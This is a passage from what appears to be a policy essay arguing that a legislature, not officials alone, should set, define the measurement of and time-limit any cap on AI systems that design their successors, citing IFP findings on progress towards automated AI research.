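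The terms suit an order against one model much better than a cap on AI systems that design their successors. The danger that a cap addresses would build up over months in several companies at once, and no single event would mark its beginning or end. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less understanding of how much it would accelerate AI and what risks it would bring. A legislature could reasonably act on that evidence, since proof might come too late. But if officials could set and adjust the cap by themselves, they would control how fast a whole industry may advance, with no natural point at which that control would end. The law should therefore set the limit, specify how officials measure it, and end it on a fixed date unless legislators vote to keep it.
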